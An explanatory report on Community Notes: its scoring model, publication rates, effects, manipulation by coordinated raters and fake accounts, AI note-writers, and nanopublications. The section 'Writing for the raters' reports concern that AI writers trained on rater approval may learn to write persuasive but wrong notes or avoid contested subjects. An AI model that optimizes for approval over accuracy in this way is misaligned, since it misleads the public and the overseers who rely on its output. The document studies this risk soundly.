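In Community Notes, users of a social network, rather than professional fact-checkers, write short corrections to posts. Other users rate the corrections, and an algorithm decides which ones to show under the post. Twitter, now X, launched the system in January 2021 as Birdwatch. Meta copied it and, on 7 April 2025, stopped adding new fact-check labels to posts in the United States, according to Meta's *Testing Begins for Community Notes on Facebook, Instagram and Threads* (2025).

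If the campaign group posted the bus photo on X, the water engineer who recognised Mill Road could write a note for it herself, without having to persuade a fact-checking organisation to take up her objection.

### From draft to display

To join Community Notes, contributors need six months of activity on X, a verified phone number and a clean record, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues, 2026). New contributors can only rate other people's notes. They gain points when their rating matches the note's eventual status and lose points when it doesn't, and they can write notes once their score reaches 5. This gives newcomers some reason to guess how everyone else will rate a note.

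Suppose the engineer has earned her points. She writes "These buses were queuing because a water main had burst" and links to the water company's announcement. Her note might then go through these stages:

| Time | Event | Status of the note |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 08:00 | The campaign group posts the photo | |
| Monday, 11:00 | The engineer submits her note, which only contributors can see | Needs more ratings |
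| Monday and Tuesday | Contributors rate it, and X recalculates all scores every hour | Needs more ratings |
| Tuesday, 09:15 | Its score passes the threshold, and X holds it back briefly to collect more ratings | Helpful, on hold |
| Tuesday, 10:00 | X shows it to everyone under the post | Helpful |
| The next 13 days | New ratings can still remove it | Can change |
| Two weeks after submission | X locks the status | Permanent |

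The lock keeps a note's status stable, but it can also preserve a mistake. The engineer in the bus-lane story found the sensor fault after five months. If contributors had already approved a note confirming the 18%, her discovery would not have changed the note's status.

### The scoring model

In the first version of Birdwatch, the notes with the most "helpful" votes won. Contributors tended to approve notes by people on their own political side, so Twitter replaced vote-counting with bridging, which ranks notes by agreement among people who usually disagree. The method comes from recommender systems that predict how someone will rate a film. For each pair of rater and note, it predicts a rating between 0 ("not helpful") and 1 ("helpful"), with 0.5 for "somewhat helpful":

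predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u·f_n

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| μ | The average level of all ratings |
| i_u | How generous this rater is compared with others |
| i_n | How helpful the note is once the other terms have explained what they can |
| f_u | The rater's position on a scale of viewpoints |
| f_n | The note's position on the same scale |

The product f_u·f_n is positive if the rater and the note are on the same side of the scale, and negative if they are on opposite sides. The software chooses the values that minimise the squared prediction errors across all the ratings, plus a penalty for large values. This means estimating about 9 million numbers for roughly 3 million notes and 1.5 million raters, according to *Needs More Ratings* (Laprevotte, 2026). The penalty weight is 0.15 on μ, i_u and i_n but only 0.03 on f_u and f_n, so the model attributes support to shared viewpoints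 where possible.

Suppose μ is 0.2 and everyone who rates the engineer's note has an i_u of 0.1. They all call the note helpful, which counts as 1, so the last two terms must add up to the remaining 0.7. Half of the raters like bus lanes and have an f_u of +0.6, and the other half dislike them and have −0.6. Raising f_n would improve the prediction for one half and worsen it for the other, so the software leaves f_n at zero and sets i_n to 0.7.

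A second note reads "More lies from people who hate buses". It gets the same unanimous ratings, but only from people at +0.6, so f_n can explain much of the support at a lower penalty. The combination with the lowest penalty is i_n = 0.25 and f_n = 0.75, which gives 0.25 + 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.70.

| | Engineer's note | Partisan note |
|---|---|---|
| i_n | 0.70 | 0.25 |
| f_n | 0 | 0.75 |
| Predicted rating from someone who likes bus lanes | 1.0 | 1.0 |
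| Predicted rating from someone who dislikes them | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The model predicts that people who dislike bus lanes would reject the second note, although none of them has rated it. (These values assume a large number of ratings and keep the raters' own values fixed.)

X displays a note only if i_n is at least 0.40, f_n is between −0.5 and 0.5, and the note passes several smaller tests. The partisan note fails the first two tests, and more votes from the same side would not get it displayed. *Gaming Consensus* (Selvam, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), written by a team that includes four of X's Community Notes staff, makes the same point: even a large and unanimous group leaves i_n low if its members share a viewpoint.

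The software infers contributors' viewpoints from their past ratings, and X places them on a single scale. An expert consulted for *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, a March 2026 opinion by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, described how this could go wrong. In a country with a prominent liberal-conservative divide, contributors might rate notes according to their feelings about a football star. The software would then look for agreement between his fans and his critics. In a society with several overlapping divisions, a note could win support from both ends of the scale even though a minority that the scale does not capture objects to it.

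### Why good notes wait for more ratings

The penalty on i_n also holds back notes with few ratings. Laprevotte calculates that it has the same effect as giving every note 8.97 "ghost ratings" of zero helpfulness. If r is the average rating left after subtracting the other terms, and k is the number of ratings, then:

i_n = r·k / (k + 8.97)

With few ratings the ghosts pull the score well below r, and with many they hardly matter. The formula gives the number of ratings a note needs to reach 0.40:

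| Average left over (r) | Ratings needed (k) |
|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12 |
| 0.60 | 18 |
| 0.50 | 36 |
| 0.45 | 72 |
| 0.40 | No number is enough |

The engineer's note, at 0.70, needs 12 ratings, while a note at 0.50 needs three times as many, even if its raters come equally from both sides. This keeps X from publishing a note just because a few people happened to like it, and makes it harder for a small group to push one through.

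It can also make a favourable rating lower a note's score. A note with 18 ratings averaging 0.60 has a score of 0.4004 and just passes. Suppose a nineteenth person calls it helpful, but she rates other notes so generously that only 0.30 of her rating is left over. The score falls to 0.397, and the note no longer qualifies.

Laprevotte recalculated the scores and found 529,847 notes that passed all of the main model's other tests but scored below 0.40. About a third of them (178,783) had a high enough average and fell short only because they had too few ratings. Their status is "needs more ratings", but among the older notes in this group, 44.3% received no more from qualified raters after the first day, and 68.8% received none after the third.

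### How many notes appear, and how late

Between January 2021 and January 2025, contributors wrote 1,614,743 notes on about a million posts. Mohammadi and colleagues found that 8.3% of these notes reached "helpful" status, while 87.7% remained at "needs more ratings". Most of the rest were rated unhelpful. According to Fortune (2025), the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas (DDIA) found that X left more than 90% of 1.76 million notes unpublished. The share reaching "helpful" status was slightly higher in Laprevotte's more recent data, at 10.7% of notes written between November 2025 and August 2026 (91,670 of 857,256).

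Several people may write notes on the same post, so the share of posts that get a displayed note is higher, at 13.55% of posts with at least one proposed note. Donald Trump's August 2023 post of his police mugshot attracted 90 notes, more than any other post in the four-year dataset, but none was displayed. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that rival notes may divide the raters' attention.

A low publication rate can also discourage writers. Indicator compared contributors whose first note scored just above 0.4, and was published, with those whose first note scored just below. The first group was 5% more likely to write again. The share of notes that X published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025, by Indicator's count, which excludes notes arguing that a post needs no correction.

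The average delay is usually given as 26 hours. Laprevotte counts it from when the post was published, whereas Mohammadi and colleagues describe it as the time from writing the note to reaching "helpful" status. Other studies put the average at 15, 24 and 66 hours. The studies cover different periods and samples, but all of these delays are long compared with the life of a typical viral post.

### Effects on resharing

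A displayed note makes people less likely to spread a post. In an experiment by Birdwatch's developers, users who saw notes were 25% to 34% less likely to like or share the posts. Later studies, which Laprevotte summarises, found that notes reduced reshares of misleading posts by 45% to 62%.

These reductions apply only after the note appears. In a 2024 study that Mohammadi's team reviews, Renault and colleagues found that reposts then fell by nearly half, but that a post had typically reached 80% of its audience before the note appeared. If reposts follow the same pattern as audience, halving the remaining fifth prevents only about a tenth of all reposts. That would help explain why another study found little overall reduction in engagement with misinformation when X introduced notes to more users.

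People who see a post before it receives a note may never see the note. Meta partly addresses this by notifying users who had already commented on or reposted the post, but it doesn't notify those who saw and believed it without interacting with it.

Notes also have side effects. Authors are more likely to delete a post that receives a note, which limits its further spread. But replies to posts with notes become angrier, by 13.2% in one study that Mohammadi and colleagues cite, and smaller accounts often gain followers after a note draws attention to them.

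### Accuracy of published notes

The notes that are shown seem mostly accurate. In a 2024 JAMA study that Laprevotte cites, medical professionals judged 98% of the notes they examined about COVID-19 vaccines to be correct. Another study found that Birdwatch contributors and professional fact-checkers agreed far more often than they disagreed. Vaccines are a favourable test because contributors can link to extensive published research, so the 98% figure is weaker evidence for the accuracy of notes on a war in progress or a politician's motives.

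Contributors also depend on professional fact-checkers. About one note in twenty cites a fact-checking organisation, and the share is higher on sensitive topics. If more of these organisations close, contributors will have fewer checks to cite.

The system is much worse at publishing every accurate note. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that X never showed 74% of the accurate notes about the 2024 US presidential election, according to Mohammadi and colleagues. Notes on polarising subjects are less likely to be shown because people on one side may rate a correct note unhelpful.

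### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a rule for publishing more notes without replacing the scoring model. A new note qualifies if its ratings are at least as favourable as those of five notes X has already published, in every respect the rule measures. The rule ignores the notes' subjects, so a precedent for the engineer's note could be about vaccines.

It divides raters into two sides according to the sign of f_u and takes four measurements on each side. The engineer's note would compare with one invented precedent like this:

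| Measurement (side A / side B) | Engineer's note | Older published note |
|---|---|---|
| Support, adjusted for the raters' generosity | 3.4 / 2.9 | 2.8 / 2.1 |
| Opposition, adjusted in the same way | 0.2 / 0.4 | 0.9 / 1.2 |
| Number of ratings | 9 / 8 | 8 / 6 |
| Ratings from people far from the middle | 3 / 2 | 2 / 2 |

Her note beats this precedent because it has at least as much support, as many ratings and as many raters from the far ends, and no more opposition. It needs to beat four more precedents. It must also have a minimum amount of support, worth about eight typical ratings, and no note that X has rated unhelpful may have equally good or better numbers. Finally, her note must still qualify after the software adds one imaginary rating of maximum opposition to either side.

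This rule adds up the support for a note instead of averaging it with artificial ratings. As long as the values assigned to raters stay fixed, an extra favourable rating can never stop a note from being shown.

Laprevotte tested the rule by replaying the ratings of 857,256 notes in the order they arrived. The rule published 105,019 notes, compared with X's 91,670. It published 69,074 (75.4%) of the notes that X did, missed the other 22,596 and added 35,945. He suggests using the rule alongside X's system, which would keep the missed notes and raise X's total by 39.2%. For notes that both systems published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours, a small gain compared with a delay of about a day. The mean gain was 9.3 hours because X took very long to publish some notes.

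Laprevotte judged the added notes by ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random. These ratings are a fairer test than ordinary ones, which come from people who chose to rate. Of the random raters' ratings, 85.8% were "helpful" for the added notes, compared with 86.5% for the notes that only X published and 90.8% for all of X's notes. So the added notes were about as good as X's more doubtful choices, but worse than its average.

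About a third of the notes that the rule published before the two-week lock no longer met its conditions when the lock took effect. Rechecking them until then would leave 22,351 additions, with a helpful share of 91.0%. A replay also can't show how people would have rated the notes if X had displayed them. The rule would make it harder for organised groups to block a note but easier for them to get one published.

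### Meta, TikTok and YouTube

The other large platforms say they based their systems on X's algorithm, but they have changed the design and publish much less about it. The table follows the comparison in *Beyond Community Notes* (Lloyd, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025).

| | X | Meta | TikTok | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Community Notes | Community Notes | Footnotes | Notes |
| Pilot launched or announced | January 2021 | January 2025 | April 2025 | June 2024 |
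| Who rates notes | Users | Users | Users | Outsiders paid by YouTube |
| Scoring code | Public | Not public | Not public | Not public |
| Notes and ratings | Public | Not public | Not public | Not public |

X invites anyone to audit its code and data. It releases the ratings after 48 hours, and there were 126.9 million by January 2025. Outsiders can use them to recalculate the scores, as Laprevotte did to test his rule. DDIA warns that the dataset is too large to analyse easily without cloud computing. X sells the data needed to measure a note's effect on engagement, and it does not publish how it admits contributors.

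Other platforms mostly publish headline numbers. A public comment to the Oversight Board (2025) cites TikTok's figure of 80,000 users who initially qualified for Footnotes, and notes that nobody outside the company can check how much those users contribute. YouTube's system is so small that Indicator called it impossible to detect with the naked eye.

Meta requires exactly one link with every note, according to its *Community Notes PAO Request* (2025). Meta gives no fixed number of ratings for publication because the number depends on who the raters are. In 2025, a Meta executive disclosed that the company had published only 6% of the notes written by then, according to Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes*.

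In the opinion Laprevotte cites, the Oversight Board questioned whether notes could deal with harmful misinformation, given the delays and the small number published. It advised Meta to leave out some countries when expanding the system, including those with a history of organised disinformation. Meta replied in its *Community Notes PAO*, updated in June 2026, that it was "taking the time to approach this thoughtfully" and would consider the Board's criteria. Laprevotte writes that Meta itself concluded the system was too slow and too easy to manipulate for use in more countries, but Meta did not say this in its statement.

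Three months later, on 9 September 2026, Meta announced tests of Community Notes in 16 Spanish-speaking countries as a step towards replacing its professional fact-checking programme there, according to the Buenos Aires Times' *Meta tests fact-check replacement in Latin America* (2026). Users will not see notes during the tests. Meta plans to launch fully once it is confident that the product works well, according to Engadget's *Meta is testing Community Notes in Latin America. Fact checkers are worried* (2026). Mündges (2026), in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like*, objects that Meta has not said what result would persuade it to keep the fact-checkers.

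To support the expansion, Meta cited US figures of 1.4 million contributors, more than 50,000 notes, and 200 million people who saw a note in July 2026. Mündges compares the 50,000 notes with the 49.3 million pieces of content that carried fact-check labels in the European Union in 2025. The comparison is rough because the EU is a larger market, but it reflects a difference in design. Once a fact-checker has rated a claim, Meta's software can label copies of it automatically, whereas contributors have to write and approve a new note for each copy. Under the old US programme, a rating of "false" also reduced a post's reach, which a note does not do.

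Indicator found notes on only 3.0% of the Instagram posts that the US fact-checkers of the news agency AFP had examined since April 2025, compared with 20.5% on X. A Meta spokesperson told Indicator that on a given day the company now labels twice as many US posts with notes as it used to label with fact-checks. Both claims could be true if contributors choose different posts than fact-checkers would have.

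Better data would help settle this. Meta told the Oversight Board that it planned to publish data comparable to X's, including ratings and the history of each note's status. In its response to the Latin American tests, the Oversight Board (2026) was still asking that researchers get access before any expansion.

### What a note's status means as data

A "helpful" status in X's data means that enough raters from both ends of one scale found the note helpful, not that the note is true. People can agree on something false, particularly if it flatters both sides, and a correct note can fail because half the raters dislike its conclusion. Helpfulness also covers more than accuracy: on Meta's platforms, the reasons raters can select include whether a note is easy to understand and uses neutral language.

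"Needs more ratings" is harder to interpret. It may mean that hardly anyone saw the note, that raters divided the way they usually do, or that many people approved of it but not quite enough for it to be shown. Unlike ClaimReview's "Unproven", the status doesn't show that anyone has examined the evidence, so the note may be correct and cite a good source that nobody has checked.

It is therefore as unsafe to draw conclusions from a missing note as from a missing fact-check. Someone who sees no note under the bus photo can't tell whether nobody objected or whether the engineer's objection is stuck at eleven ratings. Notes on polarising subjects are less likely to pass, so readers are also less likely to see an objection on the subjects people argue about most.

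X's open data can fill part of that gap. They include the notes that X never displayed, so software could record that someone disputes the caption, saying a water main had burst, and that raters have not reached agreement. This is close to the dispute status that a claim record needs, but X identifies the engineer only by a pseudonym, so readers could not judge her expertise or interests. The record would also be tied to one post on X, so finding it from a copy of the photo in a newspaper would require some other method.

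Software would have to check the content of notes as well as count them, because contributors also use notes to argue that a post needs no correction. These notes often begin with "NNN", for "note not needed". Mohammadi and colleagues put 104,930 English-language notes in a category that consists largely of such comments. A program that treated every note as an objection would record these defences as disputes.

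## Manipulation of Community Notes and the arrival of AI writers

The campaign group that posted the bus photo can't delete the water engineer's note, but its supporters can join Community Notes and rate it unhelpful to keep X from displaying it. They could also try to get a false note displayed under somebody else's post. Bridging makes both harder than a simple vote count would, but researchers have found ways around it for both.

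### Burying a good note

*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025) ran X's public scoring code on simulated ratings. The researchers decided in advance which simulated notes deserved to appear, so they could count the algorithm's mistakes. With real notes, people can disagree about which ones deserved to appear. The main datasets had 20,000 notes, 10,750 raters and about 1.8 million ratings, distributed as unevenly as the real ones on X.

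The suppression rate is the share of helpful notes that the algorithm fails to publish, and the pollution rate is the share of published notes that are unhelpful. In a small test where every rater rated every note, suppression was 1.3% and pollution was 7.0%. With more realistic data, where each rater rated only some of the notes, suppression stayed above 40% even when every rater was honest, and it passed 80% when some raters were much more generous than others.

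The researchers then added bad raters, who behave normally except that they mark down notes they consider good enough to publish. When about 12% of raters did this consistently, both error rates reached 100%, even though the bad raters were not coordinating. X's algorithm has a filter that removes people whose ratings keep clashing with the notes' eventual status. This worked well when there were fairly few bad raters, but above roughly 12% they changed the eventual statuses, so their ratings no longer clashed with them. A coordinated minority of 5% to 20% could selectively suppress helpful notes with a particular slant.

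X has about 1.5 million raters, so 12% of them would be about 180,000 people, far more than a local campaign group could recruit. But a few very active raters could matter more than their number suggests. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) examined the public record from 2021 to 2025 and found that a small minority of users supplies a disproportionate share of the ratings.

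Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* describes a probable real case. A coordinated effort seems to have reduced the number of visible notes on 84 tweets by Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, and other accounts tied to the Conservative Party. Indicator could not establish who was behind it.

### Faking agreement

A bad note is displayed only if raters who usually disagree approve it, but one group could fake that disagreement. The scoring formula estimates raters' viewpoints from their past ratings alone, so if the group controlled several accounts with suitably different histories, the formula would count their joint approval as agreement between opponents. Selvam and colleagues call this "synthetic consensus".

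They used X's public data up to January 2025 to estimate how many extra ratings a note would need to rise above the 0.40 display threshold. They looked only at notes whose status X had not yet locked.

| Notes with a score below | Share that fewer than 10 extra ratings could lift |
|---|---|
| −0.05 (X's "not helpful" threshold) | 0% |
| 0.13 (the lowest quarter) | 0.5% to 1.0% |
| 0.24 (the lower half) | 7.0% to 10.7% |
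| 0.40 (every note below the display threshold) | 27.2% to 31.6% |

The lower figures assume that the accounts reach only the moderate positions that the researchers achieved in a simulation. The higher ones, including the study's headline figure of "up to 10.7%", allow any position within the range of real raters. A low score doesn't make a note false, and many notes just under 0.40 are probably decent ones that need more ratings. The accounts could not raise notes that raters had clearly rejected to 0.40. The same weakness could help a group remove a note that X already displays.

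Selvam's team put the cost of lifting one note at about $30, mostly for maintaining the accounts. But the estimate covers only the core formula, and X surrounds that formula with other checks:

- X looks for accounts with suspiciously similar rating patterns and can discard their ratings. A group that reuses its accounts on many notes becomes easier to spot.
- X recalculates each score without the most active 0.1% of raters. If the result is too low, the note has to collect more ratings.
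- A displayed note needs at least four "helpful" ratings from each side of the scale. This does little against accounts that already pose as both sides.
- As a result of this study, X also calculates a score using only ratings that it requested from contributors. If that score differs too much from the ordinary one, X withholds the note.

The new check works because attackers can choose which notes to rate but not which ones X will ask them about. If X asked a random 1% of contributors about each note, an attacker would need a hundred times as many accounts, and the cost would rise to roughly $3,000. This estimate is a calculation and does not measure how well the deployed filter performs.

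The study also assumes that nobody else rates the note in the meantime. In practice, a displayed note attracts more ratings and may lose its status. But some of the study's simplified calculations could overstate the number of ratings an attacker needs.

X's public ratings make it easy for manipulators to estimate the standing of a note or an account, but they also allowed researchers to find the weakness and propose a remedy. Meta keeps its ratings private, so outsiders can't test whether it has an equivalent defence.

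### Giving some raters more weight

Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026), in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes*, propose changing the formula itself. After allowing for generosity and viewpoint, X's model gives every rater the same influence on a note's score. Their version adds one number per rater, ρ_u:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + ρ_u·i_n + f_u·f_n

ρ_u is high for people whose ratings, after the same allowances, tend to follow the estimated quality of notes. It is close to zero for people whose ratings show no such pattern. A rater with a ρ_u of 1.5 has five times as much influence on a note's score as one with 0.3. If everyone's ρ_u is 1, the formula is the same as X's.

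The researchers tested it on 45 million ratings of 365,000 notes from the six months before the 2024 US presidential election. On heavily rated notes, it needed 26% to 40% fewer ratings than X's model to reach the same accuracy. When they added simulated coordinated attacks to the real data, the scores of the targeted notes moved much less than under X's model.

No list of good notes exists, so the proposal has to estimate note quality from the ratings. This could penalise an expert who is right when most raters are wrong. A large enough hostile group might also shift the estimates until its members looked reliable, much as the bad raters defeated the filter in Truong's simulation.

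### How AI writers join

In July 2025, X announced that it would let software write notes. It admitted the first AI writer on 2 September, according to *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), whose six authors all work on Community Notes.

Anyone can apply to run an AI writer. It first submits test notes, and X's software checks the latest 50 for broken links, abuse and opinionated language. Once it passes, it can propose notes on posts that users have flagged or questioned. X labels these notes as AI-generated, human contributors rate them, and the usual formula determines whether they are displayed.

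X limits how many notes each AI writer may submit per day, according to its recent record:

hit rate = (displayed notes − notes rated unhelpful) / all notes counted

The count leaves out notes that have fewer than ten ratings and no verdict. A writer with 100 notes in the count, of which X displayed 15 and raters rejected 5, has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. A hit rate of 20% allows the maximum of 500. By June 2026, 65 accounts had started the test, 32 had submitted a note for rating, and 19 were still active.

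### Whether AI notes do better than human ones

How AI-written notes compare with human ones depends on which notes a study compares. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, from the US think tank R Street Institute, covers 423,915 notes from September 2025 to March 2026. Twenty-four AI accounts wrote 31,464 of them, or 7.4%. X displayed 18.0% of the AI notes and 8.9% of the human ones.

Li and Bakker (2026), in *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild*, got the opposite result for their own AI writer. They compared the 1,614 notes it wrote between November 2025 and January 2026 with 1,332 human notes on the same set of posts, using 108,169 ratings. X displayed a smaller share of the AI notes than of the human notes.

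| Comparison | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| R Street Institute: displayed, out of all notes | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| R Street Institute: displayed, out of notes with a verdict | 88.8% | 68.5% |
| Li and Bakker: displayed, out of all notes | 13.07% | 18.02% |
| Li and Bakker: average score from people who rated every note on a post | 0.21 | 0.18 |

Timing explains much of the conflict. Li and Bakker's AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, whereas people could write as soon as they saw it. On posts with both kinds of note, the human note came first 66% of the time. The AI notes received a median of 22 ratings, compared with 51 for the human notes, and the formula holds back notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker recalculated the scores using only ratings from people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher, but the difference in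 how many would have been displayed was not statistically significant.

R Street's comparison has a different problem, because the two groups wrote about different posts. AI writers work from lists of posts that users have already questioned, while people can write about any post. AI writers also cannot write notes arguing that a post is not misleading. Such notes made up 17.6% of those written by people and may lower the human average.

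The 88.8% figure could also make AI writers look better than they are if they delete weak notes before raters reject them. X's own writer checks incoming ratings every minute, starting with the third, and withdraws notes that seem unlikely to succeed. It is unclear how often AI writers did this during the seven months R Street studied.

Li and Bakker's analysis of individual ratings is probably the best evidence on how people receive AI notes. On the scale from 0 to 1, neutral and left-leaning raters scored the AI notes about 0.10 higher than human ones, while right-leaning raters scored them only about 0.01 higher. This difference matters because a note needs support from both sides. Raters were more likely to credit the AI notes with good sources and less likely to call them argumentative.

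Li and Bakker found that raters said the post needed no note in 36.6% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 25.7% for human notes on the same posts. R Street describes an AI note that correctly identified the origin of a meme character but missed that the post was a joke. If the campaign group had jokingly captioned its photo "Nice new bus museum on Mill Road", an AI writer might add a note explaining that Mill Road has no museum.

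### Who runs the AI writers

Indicator reported that eight AI accounts, which it called "anonymous bots", wrote 50.3% of the notes X displayed in the first three weeks of May 2026. It concluded that power over the programme was passing to a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers.

X turned out to hold most of that power. In September 2026, Miller and colleagues described the Community Writer, a program that X's staff built and run under several accounts. In June it had written 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the displayed ones. DiResta (2026), in *Briefing*, an article written for Indicator with two of its journalists, reports that by September the program's six accounts were writing 55% of displayed notes and more than 90% of all notes from AI writers. DiResta observes that Community Notes was supposed to take decisions about misinformation away from the company. Human raters still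 decide which notes appear.

Miller and colleagues stress that their program uses the same public interface as everyone else's and is subject to the same limits. DiResta replies that X can run its own models and search its own posts for free, while outsiders have to pay. In June, the Community Writer drafted notes for about 240,000 posts, submitted notes on about 40,000 of them and had notes displayed on about 3,600. Its success rate, about 9% of submissions, was similar to that of other leading AI writers and lower than that of some prolific human writers. X's lead therefore seems to come more from volume than from better notes.

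X operates the Community Writer and has an interest in which posts receive corrections, including those of its owner, Elon Musk. None of these studies shows that the Community Writer favours anyone. X has published the program's code and main prompts, which makes it easier to inspect than most of its competitors. Even so, any blind spot in this one program now affects more than half of the notes the public sees.

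### Speed, coverage and human writers

X justifies AI writers largely by arguing that they help more posts get notes. The number of notes displayed per day rose by 86% between the start of September 2025 and 20 September 2026. In June 2026, 42% of the posts with a displayed note had no human-written proposal, so many of them might have gone uncorrected without AI writers.

AI writers have also become faster. X offers them several lists of posts, and the widest list includes posts that few people have questioned so far. The median post on that list is about three hours old, compared with ten hours on the narrowest. Only writers with a strong recent record can use the widest list, which helps explain why the Community Writer is often first while Li and Bakker's writer was often late. When the Community Writer and another writer both proposed notes on a post and neither deleted theirs, the Community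 Writer was first 60% of the time.

Writing notes faster with AI doesn't speed up their rating. R Street found a median wait of 6.0 hours between writing and verdict for AI notes and 6.3 hours for human ones, a difference that could be due to chance.

The evidence on whether AI writers are driving people away is mixed. R Street saw no sign of it up to March 2026, with people still writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. Retention was already falling before AI writers arrived. Truong and colleagues cite figures showing that 63% of authors in early 2023 were still active six months after their first note, compared with 44% in late 2024.

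The later figures look worse for human writers. If X displayed 100 notes a day before AI writers arrived, an 86% rise would bring the total to 186. X's six accounts would have written 55% of those, or 102, leaving 84 for everyone else, including other AI writers. Displayed notes from everyone but X would therefore have fallen by about 16%. This is a rough estimate, because the two percentages come from different sources and slightly different periods. It also doesn't show whether people wrote fewer notes or X displayed fewer of the notes they wrote.

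### More notes than people can rate

Volunteers have to rate whatever the AI writers produce. About 88% of notes are stuck at "needs more ratings", a share that has hardly changed in three years, according to DiResta. AI notes do need fewer ratings for each note displayed. In R Street's data, X displayed one AI note for every 304 ratings that AI notes received, compared with one for every 908 for human notes. R Street estimates that if people rated the 7,040 AI notes that had received too little attention, another 6,193 would qualify for display. This assumes that the neglected notes are as good as the ones that attracted raters, which may be optimistic.

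Some accurate notes would fail even with more ratings. After the Los Angeles mayoral primary in June 2026, posts falsely claimed that the conservative candidate Spencer Pratt had received none of the 24,000 votes in a late count. Dozens of people wrote notes correcting the claim, but none of the notes won enough agreement, according to *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election*. DiResta (2026) recounts in *I Built an AI Bot to Fact-Check the Midterms* that AI writers failed too. She built her own AI writer and found that many local government websites block automated visitors, so her program often has to wait for a journalist to repeat what an official has already published.

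In October 2026, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, reported that X's notes had missed 93.1% of the false claims it examined about the US midterm elections (summarised in The Straits Times, *X Community Notes ‘failed’ to flag US election falsehoods, study says*, 2026). AI accounts were by then writing most of the displayed notes, so a shortage of writers can't be the whole explanation.

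### Writing for the raters

The Community Writer is designed to write notes that raters will approve. One of its two writing models learned from notes that people had found helpful. Another model predicts which posts will have a note displayed, and the program skips many of the others. On the widest list, this selection reduced the program's coverage of posts that later received a successful human note from 73.4% to 55.8%.

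That saves volunteers' time, but it also gives AI writers little reason to attempt corrections that one side will resent. The limits on submissions have the same effect on outside writers, because notes that fail to win agreement lower their hit rate. A false post about an election may have no note because the software has learned to avoid the subject.

Li, De and colleagues, three of whom work on Community Notes, argue in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) that both people and AI systems should write notes, but that people with different viewpoints should decide which ones appear. In their view, the public can trust the result because neither the company nor a model makes that decision. The ratings can also teach models to write more accurate and less biased notes. They recognise the risk that a model could learn to write persuasive notes that are wrong.

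No one yet knows how often that happens. R Street, Li and Bakker, and X's engineers mainly measured how raters received the notes, not whether the notes were true. In Li and Bakker's data, raters who criticised AI notes called them incorrect about as often (24.0%) as raters who criticised human notes (22.6%). That is mildly reassuring, but a rater persuaded by a false note won't mark it as incorrect.

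A proposed note can also mislead people without being approved. In October 2025, one wrongly stated that an MSNBC video of a protest in Boston dated from 2017. X never displayed the note to the public, but screenshots spread, and Senator Ted Cruz relied on them in a post that he later deleted, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025). Software that gathered undisplayed notes as evidence of disputes would have collected this one, so it would need to record that the note was only proposed and whether a person or a program wrote it. X's public data include both facts.

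## Nanopublications and retraction notices in science

The water engineer's note about the burst main would be tied to one post on X and would appear under a pseudonym. Scientists have a format with neither limit, called a nanopublication. It is a single assertion that somebody publishes as data under their own name, with a record of where it came from, and anyone else can publish a signed objection to it. In science, a retraction can also change the public status of a whole paper years after publication.

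### The three parts of a nanopublication

In December 2023, a beetle researcher published a nanopublication about two Madagascan species names. Page (2024), who works on biodiversity data, examined it on his blog. In plain notation, it looks roughly like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Assertion | *Helictopleurus dorbignyi* is a subjective synonym of *Helictopleurus halffteri* |
| Provenance | Basis: comparison of the type specimens. Source: a link to the publisher's platform |
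| Publication details | Created: 24 December 2023. Author: a researcher's ORCID number. Signature: a long string of characters |

The assertion means both names refer to the same species, and "subjective" marks this as an expert's judgement. Type specimens are the individual animals that fix the meaning of each name. An ORCID is a permanent identifier for a researcher.

*Nanopublication-Based Semantic Publishing and Reviewing* (2022) distinguishes a nanopublication's provenance, which explains how the assertion came about, from its publication details, which cover the nanopublication itself. The two can name different people. In *Nanoarguments*, Balseiro describes a curator who publishes another researcher's assertion, so the provenance names the researcher and the publication details name the curator. An SBOM similarly distinguishes a component's producer from the SBOM's author.

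The author signs the nanopublication digitally. Software also builds a hash of the content into the nanopublication's web address, so anyone can check a copy from any server (Nanopub Registry, *What measures have been taken towards long-term stability of the nanopublication identifiers?*, 2026). As a result, nobody can edit a nanopublication, even to add that it is wrong.

### How many exist, and who writes them

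On 4 May 2026, the main registry held 79,672 signed nanopublications from 616 people and programs, according to *A Robust Decentralized Infrastructure for Trust-Aware Open Knowledge Sharing* (2026). A Nanopub Registry server in Vienna listed 87,631 from 694 on 19 August. Registries can accept different material, so the difference between the two figures is not an exact measure of growth. An archive of an older network holds about 11 million more, mostly unsigned, according to Nanopub Registry's *How many nanopublications have been published?* (2026). Nearly all of those existed by 2018, when *Nanopublications* (2018) counted 10.8 million and found that a few "power-users" dominated the list of authors.

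The totals overstate the number of scientific findings. A bot belonging to FIP Wizard, a data-management tool, signed about 41% of the current nanopublications that the main registry could attribute to a known key, and the ten most active signers accounted for about 87%. The format can also hold reviews, descriptions of methods and endorsements of other users, and the registry uses it to report how many nanopublications exist.

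Most scientific nanopublications are in biology and medicine, where they record claims about such things as links between genes and diseases, drug interactions and interactions between species. Researchers have also used them for linguistic data and a gazetteer of historical periods. A recent review of quantum computing in biodiversity research produced 238 nanopublications, according to *Stackable Citation Knowledge*.

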